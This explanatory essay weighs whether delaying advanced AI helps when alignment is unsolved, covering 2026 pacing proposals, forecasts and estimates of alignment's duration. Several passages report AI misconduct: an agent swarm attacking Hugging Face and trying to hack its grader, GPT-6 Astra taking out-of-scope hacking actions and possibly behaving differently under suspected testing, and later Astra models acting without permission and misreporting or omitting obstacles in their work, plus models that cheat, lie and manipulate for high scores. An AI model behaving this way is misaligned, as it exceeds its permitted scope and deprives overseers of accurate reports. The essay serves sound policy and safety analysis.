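# Is it worth delaying advanced AI when nobody knows how to make it safe?

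## What is being asked, and why it is asked now

A pure delay is a measure that affects the risk from artificial intelligence (AI) only by making very powerful AI arrive later. It includes no method for making that AI safe. Critics call such measures pointless because they expect the dangerous system to arrive eventually with the same flaws. Defenders reply that safety researchers need time more than anything else, and that a delay gives them some. For years this was a side argument among a few specialists. In 2026 the heads of leading AI companies joined it and asked for more time, and several forecasters came to believe that very powerful AI would arrive soon.

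### The terms

A delay by itself, if it helps at all, helps only through what people do with the extra time, just as postponing an exam helps only the students who use the time to study. Few actual proposals call for delay alone. The plan that Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, set out in September 2026 combines slower development with outside evaluators who work inside each company. Those evaluators might catch a dangerous fault, which would be worth something even without a delay. Anyone judging the plan therefore has to value the inspections and the added time separately, and the time is much harder to value.

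Existential risk is the chance of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Permanent rule by machines that nobody could switch off would be such a loss, even if everyone lived. A pandemic that killed one person in ten would be among the worst events in history, but it would not meet the definition because the survivors could rebuild.

Alignment means making an AI system reliably pursue what its developers intend, even when it is more capable than they are. A builder whose client wants a house to pass inspection can get the certificate by bribing the inspector instead of building the house soundly. Something like this has already happened with AI. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) describes an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents (AI programs that carry out long tasks on their own) attacked targets unrelated to their assignment, including the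 model-sharing company Hugging Face, and tried to hack the "grader" that scored their work.

Superintelligence is AI that outperforms the best human experts at virtually every intellectual task. A chess program beats every grandmaster but cannot draft a will. A superintelligence would outperform experts at both, as well as at chemistry, persuasion and the design of further AI.

Finally, a timeline is the time from now until AI is powerful enough to cause an existential catastrophe. Someone who has a five-year timeline in December 2026 expects such a system around the end of 2031. But people use the word in different ways. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz lists several end points that people have in mind, from the first system with some particular capability to the moment after which human decisions no longer change the outcome. Two people who give different dates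 may therefore be predicting different events.

### Three sizes of delay

A developer can hold back a training run for a few weeks, as OpenAI did in the summer of 2026. It needs nobody's consent and can reverse the decision the same day, but its rivals continue their own work.

A law could slow all of one country's developers by, say, a year, but it would not bind anyone abroad. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlines legislation built on five principles. Three concern inspection: risk assessments, testing and auditing, and the embedded evaluators. The other two concern speed. One is a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design their own successors without human involvement, and the other is a general pacing of the most advanced models.

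A treaty could postpone superintelligence by a decade or more, but it would have to include at least the United States and China. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, wants a delay closer to this scale. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) proposes pausing AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then negotiating an international slowdown. If the talks failed and China's leaders seemed determined to race, he would resume development as slowly as possible without losing to them. He disagrees with Amodei mostly about how much slowdown is needed. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small requires many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead over China, and he reads Amodei as believing that a domestic slowdown would probably be enough.

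An objection to one kind of delay may not hold for another. Nobody can do much research in a fortnight, but they may be able to in a decade. The political objections to a treaty don't apply to a company that idles its own machines.

### What a complete solution would be

The question of delay would not matter if developers had a complete solution, meaning a method known in advance to keep a superintelligence safe. Engineers usually learn from failures such as bridge collapses, but if a system can cause an existential catastrophe, its first serious failure could leave no chance to try again. Developers therefore have to gain confidence in a method by working on weaker systems, and that confidence has to hold for a stronger system in circumstances that no test included.

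OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), wrote about this difficulty in *An Alien Mind*, an essay OpenAI published in September. According to The Indian Express' *No one ready for smarter AI, OpenAI chief scientist warns in essay*, he distinguishes goal alignment, a system's adherence to set objectives, from value alignment, its ability to generalise from a set of principles, and considers the latter harder. Smarter systems encounter settings increasingly unlike their training, where the values they learned may fail to carry over. He also wants future systems to hold human values whether or not they believe people are supervising them. This is hard to test because a test is a form of supervision, and a capable system may recognise it as one.

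Pachocki says that "no lab has solved alignment and monitoring to a sufficient degree" to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer, a statement that Mint's *OpenAI chief scientist warns future AI could manipulate, bargain with or blackmail* also quotes. He has inside knowledge only of his own lab, but a company that had solved these problems would have strong commercial reasons to announce it.

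Amodei is more hopeful, though he does not claim a finished method either. In his November essay, he writes that he believes AI can be built safely, that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise, and that the right choices can make the risks very small but never zero. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz objects that Amodei asserts that AI can be built safely but does not argue for it. The objection seems fair to the essay's opening, but it does not change the fact that the two companies' own documents describe work still to do.

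### How the question arose

For a long time, most people who worried about AI dismissed the idea of slowing it. They thought too many companies and governments wanted the technology, and that if careful developers held back, careless ones would take the lead. They also needed the goodwill of AI researchers, who were unlikely to welcome a campaign against their work. So they tried to find a technical way to make AI safe before the technology arrived. The researcher Katja Grace challenged this dismissal of slowing AI in an essay in December 2022. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation, published an open letter asking for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, but the leading developers carried on.

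Amodei thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, because nobody could say what to do with the extra time. The models of that year could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to much effect, and he compares research on their alignment to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He changed his mind in 2026 because AI had begun to speed up its own development, and because the Hugging Face incident suggested to him that a more capable swarm, no better aligned, might take over the entire internet within 6–12 months with a network of hijacked computers. He asked for an extra year or two, but insisted that pacing development does not mean halting it.

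Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* recounts that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind expressed support. President Trump refused, saying that "whoever wins AI wins", and the Chinese side called the proposal a "Cold War playbook". In November Paul Christiano, a veteran alignment researcher, went further than the executives and called for a pause until alignment and security are in a much better state. Mowshowitz reports that Christiano thinks an AI takeover is possible within 6–12 months.

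### When AI research may run without people

The alarm of November 2026 followed an 11-week examination of Anthropic's internal research by METR, an independent organisation that assesses AI systems. METR found that since October 2025 the scores of Anthropic's models on a composite index of benchmarks had grown at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR ruled out faster growth in computing power as the cause, and its best guess is that AI accounts for about 80% of the current speed-up. Outsiders cannot check that figure properly because Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning behind it from the public version, as Rodriguez points out in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*. Another limitation is that the measured doubling covers the kinds of task that are easy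 to measure.

Forecasters care about this because of a feedback loop. If AI speeds up AI research, the next model arrives sooner and speeds it up further. The milestone they watch is the "superhuman AI researcher", roughly the point at which a company would rather dismiss all its human researchers and rely on AI than employ the best human researchers in the world with no AI. It stands in for the end of a timeline, on the assumption that such a system would soon build something much more powerful. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, now all expect it at some point in 2027 unless somebody deliberately slows development. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work arrives before 2028. They tried several ways of estimating the first date:

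| Basis of the estimate | Superhuman AI researcher arrives |
|---|---|
| The group's full model, keeping only the runs that match METR's finding for November 2026 | February 2027 (median) |
| Recent growth in AI "research taste", the judgement of which ideas and experiments are worth pursuing | July or September 2027 |
| Growth in the research speed-up that each added point of measured capability brings | July or December 2027 |
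| Anthropic's figures on how far AI has automated its research tasks | Late 2027 |
| Workers' own reports of how much AI multiplies their output | Mid-2028 |

The agreement means less than it seems to, because these estimates rely heavily on evidence from one company. The full model had also just failed badly. Less than three months earlier, even its most aggressive version, with parameters set by the group's Daniel Kokotajlo, gave a probability of under 4% to a speed-up as large as the one METR's report implies. Lifland and colleagues say they could reach no strong conclusion about why. They also say they published in a hurry and may have made modelling errors, though they doubt that any would overturn the main result.

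Their views have changed a lot within the year. In April, Kokotajlo's median for an easier milestone, the automation of coding, moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, according to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). In the project's August update, Brendan Halstead gave that milestone only a 60% chance by January 2030 and 80% by January 2035. Lifland's median for the superhuman researcher then fell from about 2030 to 2027, mainly because of one report.

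Others are less sure of 2027. Mowshowitz puts the chance of a superhuman researcher that year at somewhat under 50%, and would be surprised but not shocked if nothing close to it existed by the end of 2028. OpenAI is aiming for an AI researcher by March 2028, though a target is little evidence of the odds. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in its investigation, calculates that superintelligence would follow within a year if the acceleration compounds, but calls that extrapolation naive in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) is at the late end of the forecasts, but it is a research note from February and predates the evidence from Anthropic. Its model has 8 parameters, compared with 33 in the AI Futures Project's. According to the note, changing a single parameter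 in the larger model could move the automation of coding from 2028 to 2049.

A reasonable reader might conclude from this that the milestone has a serious chance of arriving in 2027, a good chance of arriving in the following five years, and some chance of arriving much later. Since August, the AI Futures Project's forecasts have assumed that development goes as fast as is technically feasible, so they give the date from which to count a delay. How much a delay matters depends on that date. In December 2026, an added year would double the time left if the milestone were due at the end of 2027, but lengthen it by about a fifth if it were due in early 2032.

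### What a judge has to decide

Anyone deciding whether to support a pure delay must first settle whether postponement can achieve anything if it solves nothing. If it can, the next questions are how long alignment might take and how much risk a delay of a given length removes when nobody knows that. The value of an extra year also depends on the stage of AI development and on who uses the year, which raises the questions of when the delay should come and what people must do with it. Supporters and opponents also need to consider what is lost by waiting and when the delay should end. The last question is how much delay anyone can actually obtain, and whether the attempt could leave the world in more danger than before.

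## Does a delay achieve anything if it solves nothing?

People who call a pure delay pointless tend to mean one of four things. They may expect the same danger to return as soon as the delay ends, or they may think that a proposal only counts as a plan if it leads to safety. They may fear that campaigning for delay takes people away from the search for a solution. Or they may suspect that no solution exists, so a delay would only postpone the catastrophe. Critics often treat these as a single objection, but someone can reasonably accept one and reject the others.

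### The danger returns when the delay ends

*Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022) quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to warn that advanced AI could kill everyone. He wrote that if DeepMind and Anthropic both held back, Facebook's AI laboratory would destroy the world perhaps a year later, because suitable chips are everywhere and researchers keep publishing better algorithms. He expected five more developers to be capable of destroying the world within two years of the first. Restraint by powerful developers therefore "just delays this time limit – it does not lift it". Yudkowsky does not think delay is worthless, but his premise that others would soon catch up is the best support for the view that it is.

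Suppose that AI powerful enough to cause an existential catastrophe would arrive at the end of 2031, and that a delay would move its arrival to the end of 2032. The delay changes nothing only if humanity is equally likely to be ready on both dates. That could happen if nobody would learn anything useful during 2032, if researchers would have solved the problem by the end of 2031 anyway, or if the extra knowledge would go to waste because less careful developers had caught up. All of these are possible, but none follows from the fact that nobody has a solution today, so anyone who says the delay achieves nothing has to argue for one of them.

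A short delay could help even if the work will probably take a very long time. Nobody knows how many more years of work would make alignment good enough to avoid catastrophe. If powerful AI is five years away, one added year changes the outcome only if the work takes between five and six years. Someone who expects it to take thirty years will think that unlikely. But if they give it even a 2% chance, then by their own estimate the delay could lower the risk by two percentage points, provided that developers use the solution. Grace suspects that people tend to treat a temporary delay as if it were no delay at all.

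She lists several things that change as time passes. Safety research and policy work continue. Relations between governments shift, which matters if one government's refusal to cooperate is the main obstacle. Public opinion can turn quickly, as it did in February 2020, so one year of delay might lead to further years of delay. Forethought's *Are Short AI Timelines Really Higher-Leverage?*, which discusses long timelines in general, adds that they let people build up resources before the critical period and understand strategy better.

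Grace also points out that a year's delay gives the world eight billion person-years, only a tiny fraction of which would have to be used well. But if 300 people work on alignment, a guess that circulated in 2022, only about one person-year in 27 million goes to the problem. Her points about politics and opinion are stronger because they do not depend on the number of researchers.

Yudkowsky's point is stronger when applied to the developers. Being ready requires a method that works and a developer who uses it. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, notes in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (2026) that technical research can hardly go backwards during a pause, but power could easily become more concentrated. If only the careful developers wait, a careless one may build advanced AI first and ignore what the others have learned.

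Larsen, Wasil and Jimenez argued in 2022 for more work on delay, though Larsen thought this worry was the strongest argument against their proposal. They accepted the risk because they believed most of the danger came from having no solution at all. On that view, improving the chance of finding one justifies making the winning developer somewhat less likely to use it. A delay that binds every developer avoids this trade-off.

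### A plan has to end in safety

Amodei's complaint about a pause in 2023 was that nobody knew how to use the time, and Carlsmith makes a more general version of it. Unless a pause is enforced forever, which would be hard to sustain and possibly dangerous in itself, somebody has to make progress before it ends. He therefore wants any system of restraint to leave room for safety research and to include a way of approving the next model once it is safe enough.

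But a delay can be useful without being a whole plan. Dialysis can keep a patient alive until a donor kidney arrives, even though it does not cure kidney failure. Carlsmith himself allows that stopping with no plan for what follows might be worthwhile if the danger were extreme and anything more elaborate proved too complicated at first. People could use the delay to work out the next step, with better evidence than they have now.

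The next step affects how long the delay must be. Yudkowsky and his co-author Nate Soares want to use the time to make people more intelligent, so that those people can solve alignment. Carlsmith expects this to take more than a decade if it depends on changing biological brains, because scientists would have to develop the methods, create the enhanced people and then wait for them to do the research. A one-year delay would do little for that plan unless it led to a longer one, but almost any delay can help ordinary alignment research somewhat.

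Carlsmith also applies the complaint to those who reject all restraint. In some possible futures, safety research would succeed only if development slowed down. People who refuse to slow development under any circumstances have no way to survive those futures, and Carlsmith writes that their position there amounts to "our plan is to die". Handing alignment research to AI systems does not remove the problem, since those systems also need time to do the work.

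An opponent can deny that such futures are realistic, or reply that restraint would cause disasters in other futures, for example by helping one government gain permanent control. Carlsmith concedes that the two kinds of future have to be weighed against each other. His argument is therefore a reason not to rule out delay, but it doesn't yet justify any particular delay. It best supports what he calls "building the brakes", which means acquiring the ability to stop in case stronger evidence shows that stopping is necessary.

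### Delay takes people away from the search for a solution

Larsen and his co-authors considered the objection that people solve problems by trying to solve them, not by hoping that somebody else will do it later. Alignment researchers are scarce, and one who spends a year lobbying does no research that year. The three had until recently encouraged almost every technical person they met to work on alignment. They changed their minds and recommended that 40–60% of alignment researchers work on buying time, compared with the 20% or so they thought were already doing it. This work would include testing models for dangerous behaviour, demonstrating risks in experiments and talking to AI company staff.

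Larsen and colleagues' main argument was that a researcher who works for another year adds one year of research, while one who delays powerful AI by a year gives everybody in the field an extra year. That includes the best researchers, who they thought might be more than 50–100 times as valuable as the median researcher. They wanted those people to continue their research and the others to work on delaying AI.

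Readers discussed the argument under *Instead of technical research, more people should focus on buying time* (Akash, 2022), a copy of the post on another forum. A commenter called Emrik worked out how much time a researcher would have to win. The total work done before powerful AI arrives is

N × w × t,

where N is the number of researchers, w is the average amount each does in a year, and t is the number of years left. Raising any of the three by some percentage raises the total by the same percentage. With 300 researchers, an average one contributes about 0.3% of the work. If that person leaves to work on delay, they break even by adding about 0.3% to the time.

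For a timeline of five years, 0.3% is about six days. The figure of 300 researchers was only a guess from 2022. In a field of 3,000, the delay needed would be about 15 hours, because each person's own research would be a smaller share of the total and every hour of delay would benefit more people. The delay needed is also shorter for researchers who are less productive than average. If ten of the 300 each did fifty times as much as any of the others, an ordinary researcher would need a delay of only a little over two days.

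The formula leaves out at least two things. Some research has to be done in sequence, so hiring more people does not speed it up much. A delay gives that research more time, and an added year could therefore be worth more than the formula implies. On the other side, Emrik pointed out that a good technical idea spreads and makes other researchers more productive. Someone who might have such an idea gives up more than 0.3% by leaving.

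### Who could win six days?

It is hard to see how an average researcher would postpone the work of every leading AI developer by even six days. Another commenter, Linch, guessed that about 30,000 people were trying to advance AI, a hundred times as many as worked on alignment. He concluded that a researcher would have to be a hundred times better at delaying AI than at alignment research for the switch to be worthwhile. Emrik replied that the size of the opposition cancels out of the comparison, because it makes both kinds of work less likely to succeed.

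Emrik and Linch disagree less than they seem to. If progress in AI depended only on how many people worked on it, slowing it by 0.3% would mean persuading about 100 of the 30,000 to stop. So Emrik is right about how much time the researcher needs to gain, and Linch is right that gaining it would be hard. The number of people needed could be higher, because companies can replace staff and progress also depends on computing power. Linch added that developers would gladly adopt a cheap method of alignment but would resist a request to stop building.

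Few people can expect to persuade a hundred AI researchers to quit. Those who might delay powerful AI by six days are mostly people whose decisions already bind many others. A legislator may be able to do it, or a small team that uses a test to convince several companies that a model is too dangerous to release. The managers of a single AI company are less likely to succeed, because a pause that binds only their own staff may delay powerful AI by much less than the length of the pause.

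Larsen and colleagues estimated that an hour spent on buying time would yield 1.5 to 5 quality-adjusted hours of research. They were still revising the calculation and had not published it, so readers could not check the estimate.

Several commenters thought that unskilled attempts to delay AI would do harm. Jan Kulveit argued that anyone the post could persuade to change careers was probably a poor fit for such ambitious work. He feared an influx of people who understood neither the technical problem nor the strategic one. Max Clarke worried about the reaction of mainstream AI researchers, some of whom already despised anyone they suspected of slowing them down. A clumsy campaign could gain no time and also ruin later chances of cooperation, he said, whereas someone who tries alignment research and produces nothing does no more damage than someone who goes into web development.

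If a failed campaign can do harm, a campaigner needs a considerably higher success rate to match an average researcher. Suppose a successful campaign adds 1% to the time left and a failed one takes away 0.5%. The campaigner would need to succeed about 56% of the time, compared with 33% if failure did no harm.

Clarke's comparison is too favorable to research, though. Another commenter, RobertM, replied that work meant to help alignment has often advanced AI itself, and gave OpenAI as an example. Larsen and colleagues had also warned that many of their proposals carried serious risks and would work only if people executed them extremely well. Emrik was at first enthusiastic about the multiplier argument but later added that he had become much less optimistic about buying time, though he still thought it was a high priority to look into.

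The objection is weakest against people who would never have done alignment research. Grace complains that discussions of strategy tend to assume a "we" made up of AI safety specialists, when plenty of other people have a stake. A diplomat who negotiates a slowdown doesn't take anyone away from alignment research. The objection is stronger for money, because a funder can usually spend the same grant on either alignment research or a slowdown.

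### Should everyone work on delay instead?

At the other extreme, some advocates of delay would have safety specialists give up technical alignment work. Carlsmith cites a 2024 statement by Yudkowsky and Soares's organisation, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), that the two believe humanity should not attempt technical alignment at its current level of intelligence. Carlsmith notes that Yudkowsky has elsewhere supported research into the inner workings of AI models, so his full view may be less absolute.

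Carlsmith thinks abandoning technical safety work would be a mistake. He sees many realistic futures, with and without a slowdown, in which this work improves humanity's chances, and it can also produce evidence that supports restraint. Dropping it would make sense to someone highly confident that humanity survives only if governments ban advanced AI for several decades, but he does not think anyone should be that confident.

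The multiplication behind the case for buying time also counts against putting everyone on it. If N falls to zero, so does the total, however long the delay. Suppose that k of the N researchers move to delay and that each wins g extra years. The work done is then proportional to

(N − k) × (t + gk).

This is greatest when k = N/2 − t/(2g), which is less than half of the researchers, however good they are at winning time. With 300 equal researchers and five years left, moving 40% of them would be right only if each could win about a month, so those 120 people would together have to postpone powerful AI by ten years. Larsen and colleagues can defend their 40–60% only if talents are unequal, as they describe, and the people who move give up little research. The formula also favours delay by assuming that every campaigner wins the same amount of time, when the hundredth will probably win less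 than the first.

### If alignment is impossible

Grace had heard the opinion that slowing AI is futile because "you'll probably just die a few years later". This objection is hardest to answer if alignment is impossible, because neither more time nor more research could then raise the chance of being ready above zero.

Even if a delay solves nothing, people would live through the extra years. Postponing a catastrophe that kills everyone by one year would give the roughly eight billion people alive today about eight billion more years of life in total. Saving more than 100 million newborns who each live for seventy years would add about as many. By the same calculation, even the six days that one researcher has to win would add about 130 million years of life. This calculation applies only to a catastrophe that kills people. If machines took permanent control but left everyone alive, a one-year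 delay would give people another year of self-government, which is harder to quantify.

A parent who wanted to see a child grow up would regard ten such years as a great success. A health minister might too, since they ordinarily work to postpone deaths that will come eventually. Someone who cares mainly about future generations would not, because if humanity could otherwise last for a million years, it makes almost no difference to them whether it ends in 2031 or 2032. They value a delay almost entirely for the chance that it prevents the catastrophe. Carlsmith gives future generations a large weight, so he is willing to accept a longer delay when it does reduce the risk.

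People who want powerful AI soon usually hope it will cure diseases and lengthen lives, and some of them may die waiting for it. But if nobody can make superintelligence safe, it won't bring those benefits, so there is also less to lose by waiting. Someone convinced that alignment is impossible should therefore want the longest delay available, unless enforcing it would do more harm than the extra years would do good.

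Delay would also be easier to achieve if everyone knew that alignment was impossible. Grace compares this to eating sand, which people worldwide avoid without a treaty because hardly anyone gains from it. Likewise, no developer gains from building a machine that will certainly kill its owners. But alignment may never be proved impossible, and developers who see a fair chance of success may carry on. Carlsmith doubts that humanity could hold back superintelligence forever, because any real system of restraint would be too imperfect. He also thinks that choosing never to build it would be a serious mistake, which makes sense only if alignment is possible.

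### What is left of the objections

None of the four shows that a delay without a solution is worthless, but they raise different questions for officials, developers and funders. An official who can slow every developer by law takes few researchers away from alignment, but needs a reason to expect that humanity will be readier when the delay ends, and some idea of who will use the time. A developer thinking of stopping alone has to ask who would build advanced AI first instead. For a funder, delay does compete with research, so a grant for delay has to achieve more than the same money would in a laboratory, after allowing for the harm that a failed campaign could do.

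The possibility that alignment is impossible is not a reason to hurry, but it weakens the case for delay for people who care mostly about the distant future. The more likely they think it is, the less likely they should think a delay is to save anything they value. For them, the case depends on whether alignment can be solved and whether a delay of realistic length would allow enough time to solve it.

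## How long might alignment take?

The required time is the number of years of work, counted from now, that would make alignment good enough to avoid catastrophe. Recent answers range from no time to forever, and they are hard to compare because people are answering slightly different questions. Amodei talks about extra time, beyond whatever is left before dangerous systems arrive. Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project talks about the total, and his answer depends on whether people or machines do the work. The MIRI researchers who drafted a treaty against superintelligence say how long a halt governments should prepare for, which includes a margin beyond the time alignment may turn out to need.

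People also disagree about how safe advanced AI needs to be. Someone who wants the risk of catastrophe below one in a thousand will expect alignment to take longer than someone who would accept one in twenty, even if they agree about everything else.

### No extra time

Adrià Garriga-Alonso left his job in AI safety in December 2025 because he saw "no point" in doing more speculative work on alignment. He thinks the methods developers already use will be enough, according to Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved*, which argues against his view. Quintin Pope, a machine-learning researcher, made a similar claim in October 2023, when he said in a debate with Shapira that alignment "has been basically solved" (*AI Alignment Is Solved?!*).

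Much of this confidence comes from a change in how developers build AI. In the 2010s the most impressive systems learned by trial and error. AlphaGo Zero mastered Go by playing millions of games against itself, and nobody knew how to teach human values to a system that learned that way. A language model starts by learning from a vast amount of human writing, so it picks up a fair amount about what people value before developers train it to behave well.

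Garriga-Alonso also thinks developers can make mistakes and learn from them. New models are very expensive, they improve fairly slowly during training, and progress from one to the next has been smooth, so he doesn't expect any single model to gain a decisive advantage. Jan Leike, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, likewise says that safeguards can evolve step by step along with the models.

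But a model can know what people want and still do something else. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra simulated hacking tasks before the model's release in September 2026. The model sometimes worked out that an action was outside the permitted scope but took it anyway, on the grounds that it was harmless or that nobody had explicitly forbidden it (Eastern Eye, *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns*).

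Garriga-Alonso's argument from smooth progress predates METR's finding, in November 2026, that Anthropic's models were improving almost twice as fast as before. The finding doesn't refute him, because progress can speed up and stay smooth. But faster progress leaves less time to notice a fault in one model before the next arrives, and both he and Leike rely on having that time. Anyone who expects to solve alignment by learning from mistakes therefore has a reason to want more time between models.

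Even an optimist may not think the risk is negligible. In January 2026 David Dalrymple, a programme director at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, lowered his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%, assuming no further progress on alignment.

### Months, if AI does the research

An AI system that thinks a hundred times as fast as a person does 25 years of thinking in three months. Someone who expects such systems soon might conclude that alignment will take only a few months, however hard it is for people. Recent progress in mathematics gives this view some support. According to BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026), Paul Christiano argued in a November lecture that the mathematical advances AI brought about in October 2026 surpassed those of the previous decade. He thinks machine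 learning could see similar gains, although it is messier and depends more on computing power.

AI may be less suited to alignment research than to mathematics. A computer can check every step of a formal proof, so mathematicians can accept a proof from an AI they don't trust. Nobody has a similar way to check whether an AI more capable than its makers shares their values.

In an interview that Rodriguez and Cox (2026) recorded in July, Rodriguez put a more modest version of the idea to Kokotajlo. He was told that OpenAI would learn from the Hugging Face incident and make a repetition much less likely, and was asked why developers couldn't keep fixing such problems as they arose, a month or two at a time. Kokotajlo was incredulous. He called alignment a deep unsolved problem and remarked that "most things take more than three months". He thinks solving it will probably take more than a year,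 and gave several reasons, which come up below.

### A year or two

The best-known answer comes from Amodei's September essay. He believes that "even an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong, if developers used it to advance alignment. His main reason is that models worth studying now exist, and he thinks they offer almost endless insight into how to build AI well and what happens when developers don't. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, he wants the time for alignment itself, testing, interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model) and "operational excellence".

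Mowshowitz considers the last of these central to Amodei's position. He thinks Amodei has to believe that excellent operations and moderate caution can reduce the risk to an acceptable level. If that is right, a year or two seems a sensible guess, because a company can learn to apply known methods carefully in that time. It seems much less sensible if the necessary methods don't exist yet. Mowshowitz agrees that careless developers could make the risk much worse and that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems, but he considers even Anthropic's standards woefully inadequate.

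Amodei's figure may also reflect what he thinks is achievable. In his November essay, he calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first and because the technology has great benefits. These are reasons not to ask for ten years, but they do not show that two would be enough.

The mathematician Olle Häggström thinks Amodei asks for far too little. He had compared the September plan to slowing from 90 km/h to 50 in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, when the driver needs to stop. After the November essay, he decided that slowing to 85 would have been a more accurate comparison. Anthropic had promised to wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making future models more capable. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*,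 Häggström (2026) assumes that six more generations of models separate the start of runaway self-improvement from the point of no return, so the waits would total 84 days.

Amodei also proposes a legal waiting period, initially 60 to 90 days, which an agency could lengthen. If there are six generations, as Häggström assumes, the waits would total 12 to 18 months, roughly the extra year or two that Amodei wants. The real delay would be shorter if developers kept improving AI with their older models during each wait. Häggström also thinks six generations may be a gross overestimate.

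Christiano doesn't estimate how long alignment might take, because the pause he called for would end when a condition was met rather than on a set date. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, reports that the pause would cover improvements to the algorithms behind the most advanced AI. Christiano (2026), in *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, explains that today's training produces models that pursue high scores and increasingly cheat, lie and manipulate people to get them. When developers penalise cheating, a model sometimes learns to cheat more cleverly. In his view, nobody can yet count on any of the proposed remedies, and the chance of an AI takeover would be roughly 50% if people built AI as fast and as easily as they could. His organisation, the Alignment Research Center, is working on a theoretical backup in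 case present methods fail completely, and a pause that depended on it could be long.

### A decade, or several

Kokotajlo thinks that even a decade would probably not be enough if only humans did the research. He finds it plausible that a few years would be enough with the help of a billion aligned AI researchers, each with human ability and thinking at a hundred times human speed. In three years, each of them would do three centuries' worth of thinking, so his estimate is compatible with a problem that would take people hundreds of years.

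His group's Plan A, a proposed agreement between the United States and China, would postpone superintelligence until 2040, and longer if alignment remained unsolved. Rodriguez and Cox report that he puts the chance of total catastrophe at roughly 15% even with the plan. He does not expect the world to solve alignment in time as things stand. He said this in July, when his median date for the full automation of AI research was the end of 2028. By November his baseline was an explosion of AI capabilities in 2027, according to Mowshowitz's *AI #194*. METR's report had changed his view of how much time is left, but gave him no reason to think that alignment would take less time.

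The longest finite answers come from MIRI. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a 2026 conference paper by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, proposes a halt that could last for decades. They point out that a modern AI's behaviour comes from training, which adjusts hundreds of billions of numbers or more, and not from code written line by line. Nobody can say with certainty why an AI made a particular choice, or set the numbers by hand to give it a particular goal. Developers have also failed at much easier tasks, such as preventing users from talking models into producing what their makers forbid, and preventing models from exploiting loopholes in the work they are given.

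These are good reasons to expect the work to be hard, but they don't establish how long it will take, and Scher and colleagues don't claim to know. They think a halt of about five years might reduce the risk substantially but might also be too short. Since nobody knows how hard the problem is, they want governments to be prepared for a long halt.

Yudkowsky and Soares's plan would require a long wait because it calls for enhancing human intelligence first, which Carlsmith expects to take more than a decade. Their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* argues that a superintelligence built with anything like current techniques and understanding would lead to human extinction. If they are right, a few years of improving 2026 methods is unlikely to be enough.

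### Never

Some people, including the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, argue that nobody can ever control a superintelligence, in which case the required time would be infinite. But people might be able to build a superintelligence that had no wish to harm them, and they could then be safe without controlling it, as parents can be with their grown children. Anyone who says alignment will never be possible must also show that such a system can't be built, or that nobody could know when they had succeeded.

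Researchers would have trouble finding out that alignment is impossible just by trying to solve it. After ten years of work on an impossible problem, they would probably have some partial results and no solution, much as they would after ten years on a problem that takes fifty. So a delay of a few years could show that alignment is possible, if somebody succeeded, but failure would be weak evidence that it isn't.

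### Do failures show themselves?

People who expect alignment to take little time tend to assume that developers will notice what goes wrong and be able to fix it. That seemed to be happening at OpenAI in late September 2026, when the company dropped its plan for an October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after its own safety tests. According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, the model carried on with tasks without asking permission, used outside tools when it was unsafe to do so and gave inaccurate accounts of what it had done. It had also become better at persevering with difficult tasks. OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, described a conflict between making a model more persistent and keeping it from taking unauthorised actions.

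In November OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra. According to the company's safety report, the model performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting on its work. So within about two months of shelving one model, OpenAI had another it was willing to sell, with alignment roughly back to the level of early September. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Mowshowitz thinks similar scores mean OpenAI is losing ground, because he expects the tests to become more misleading and alignment to become harder as models improve.

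AISI's simulations support the same conclusion. GPT-6 Astra completed an attack that nobody had asked for in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol and none for GPT-5.5, which AISI tested on a smaller set. Part of the increase may come from greater skill at completing attacks rather than a greater tendency to attempt them. Eastern Eye reports that OpenAI's usual safeguards were off and that the model may have behaved differently because it suspected a simulation. The figures are therefore a poor measure of how often Astra would do this in ordinary use, but they give no sign that alignment is keeping up with capabilities.

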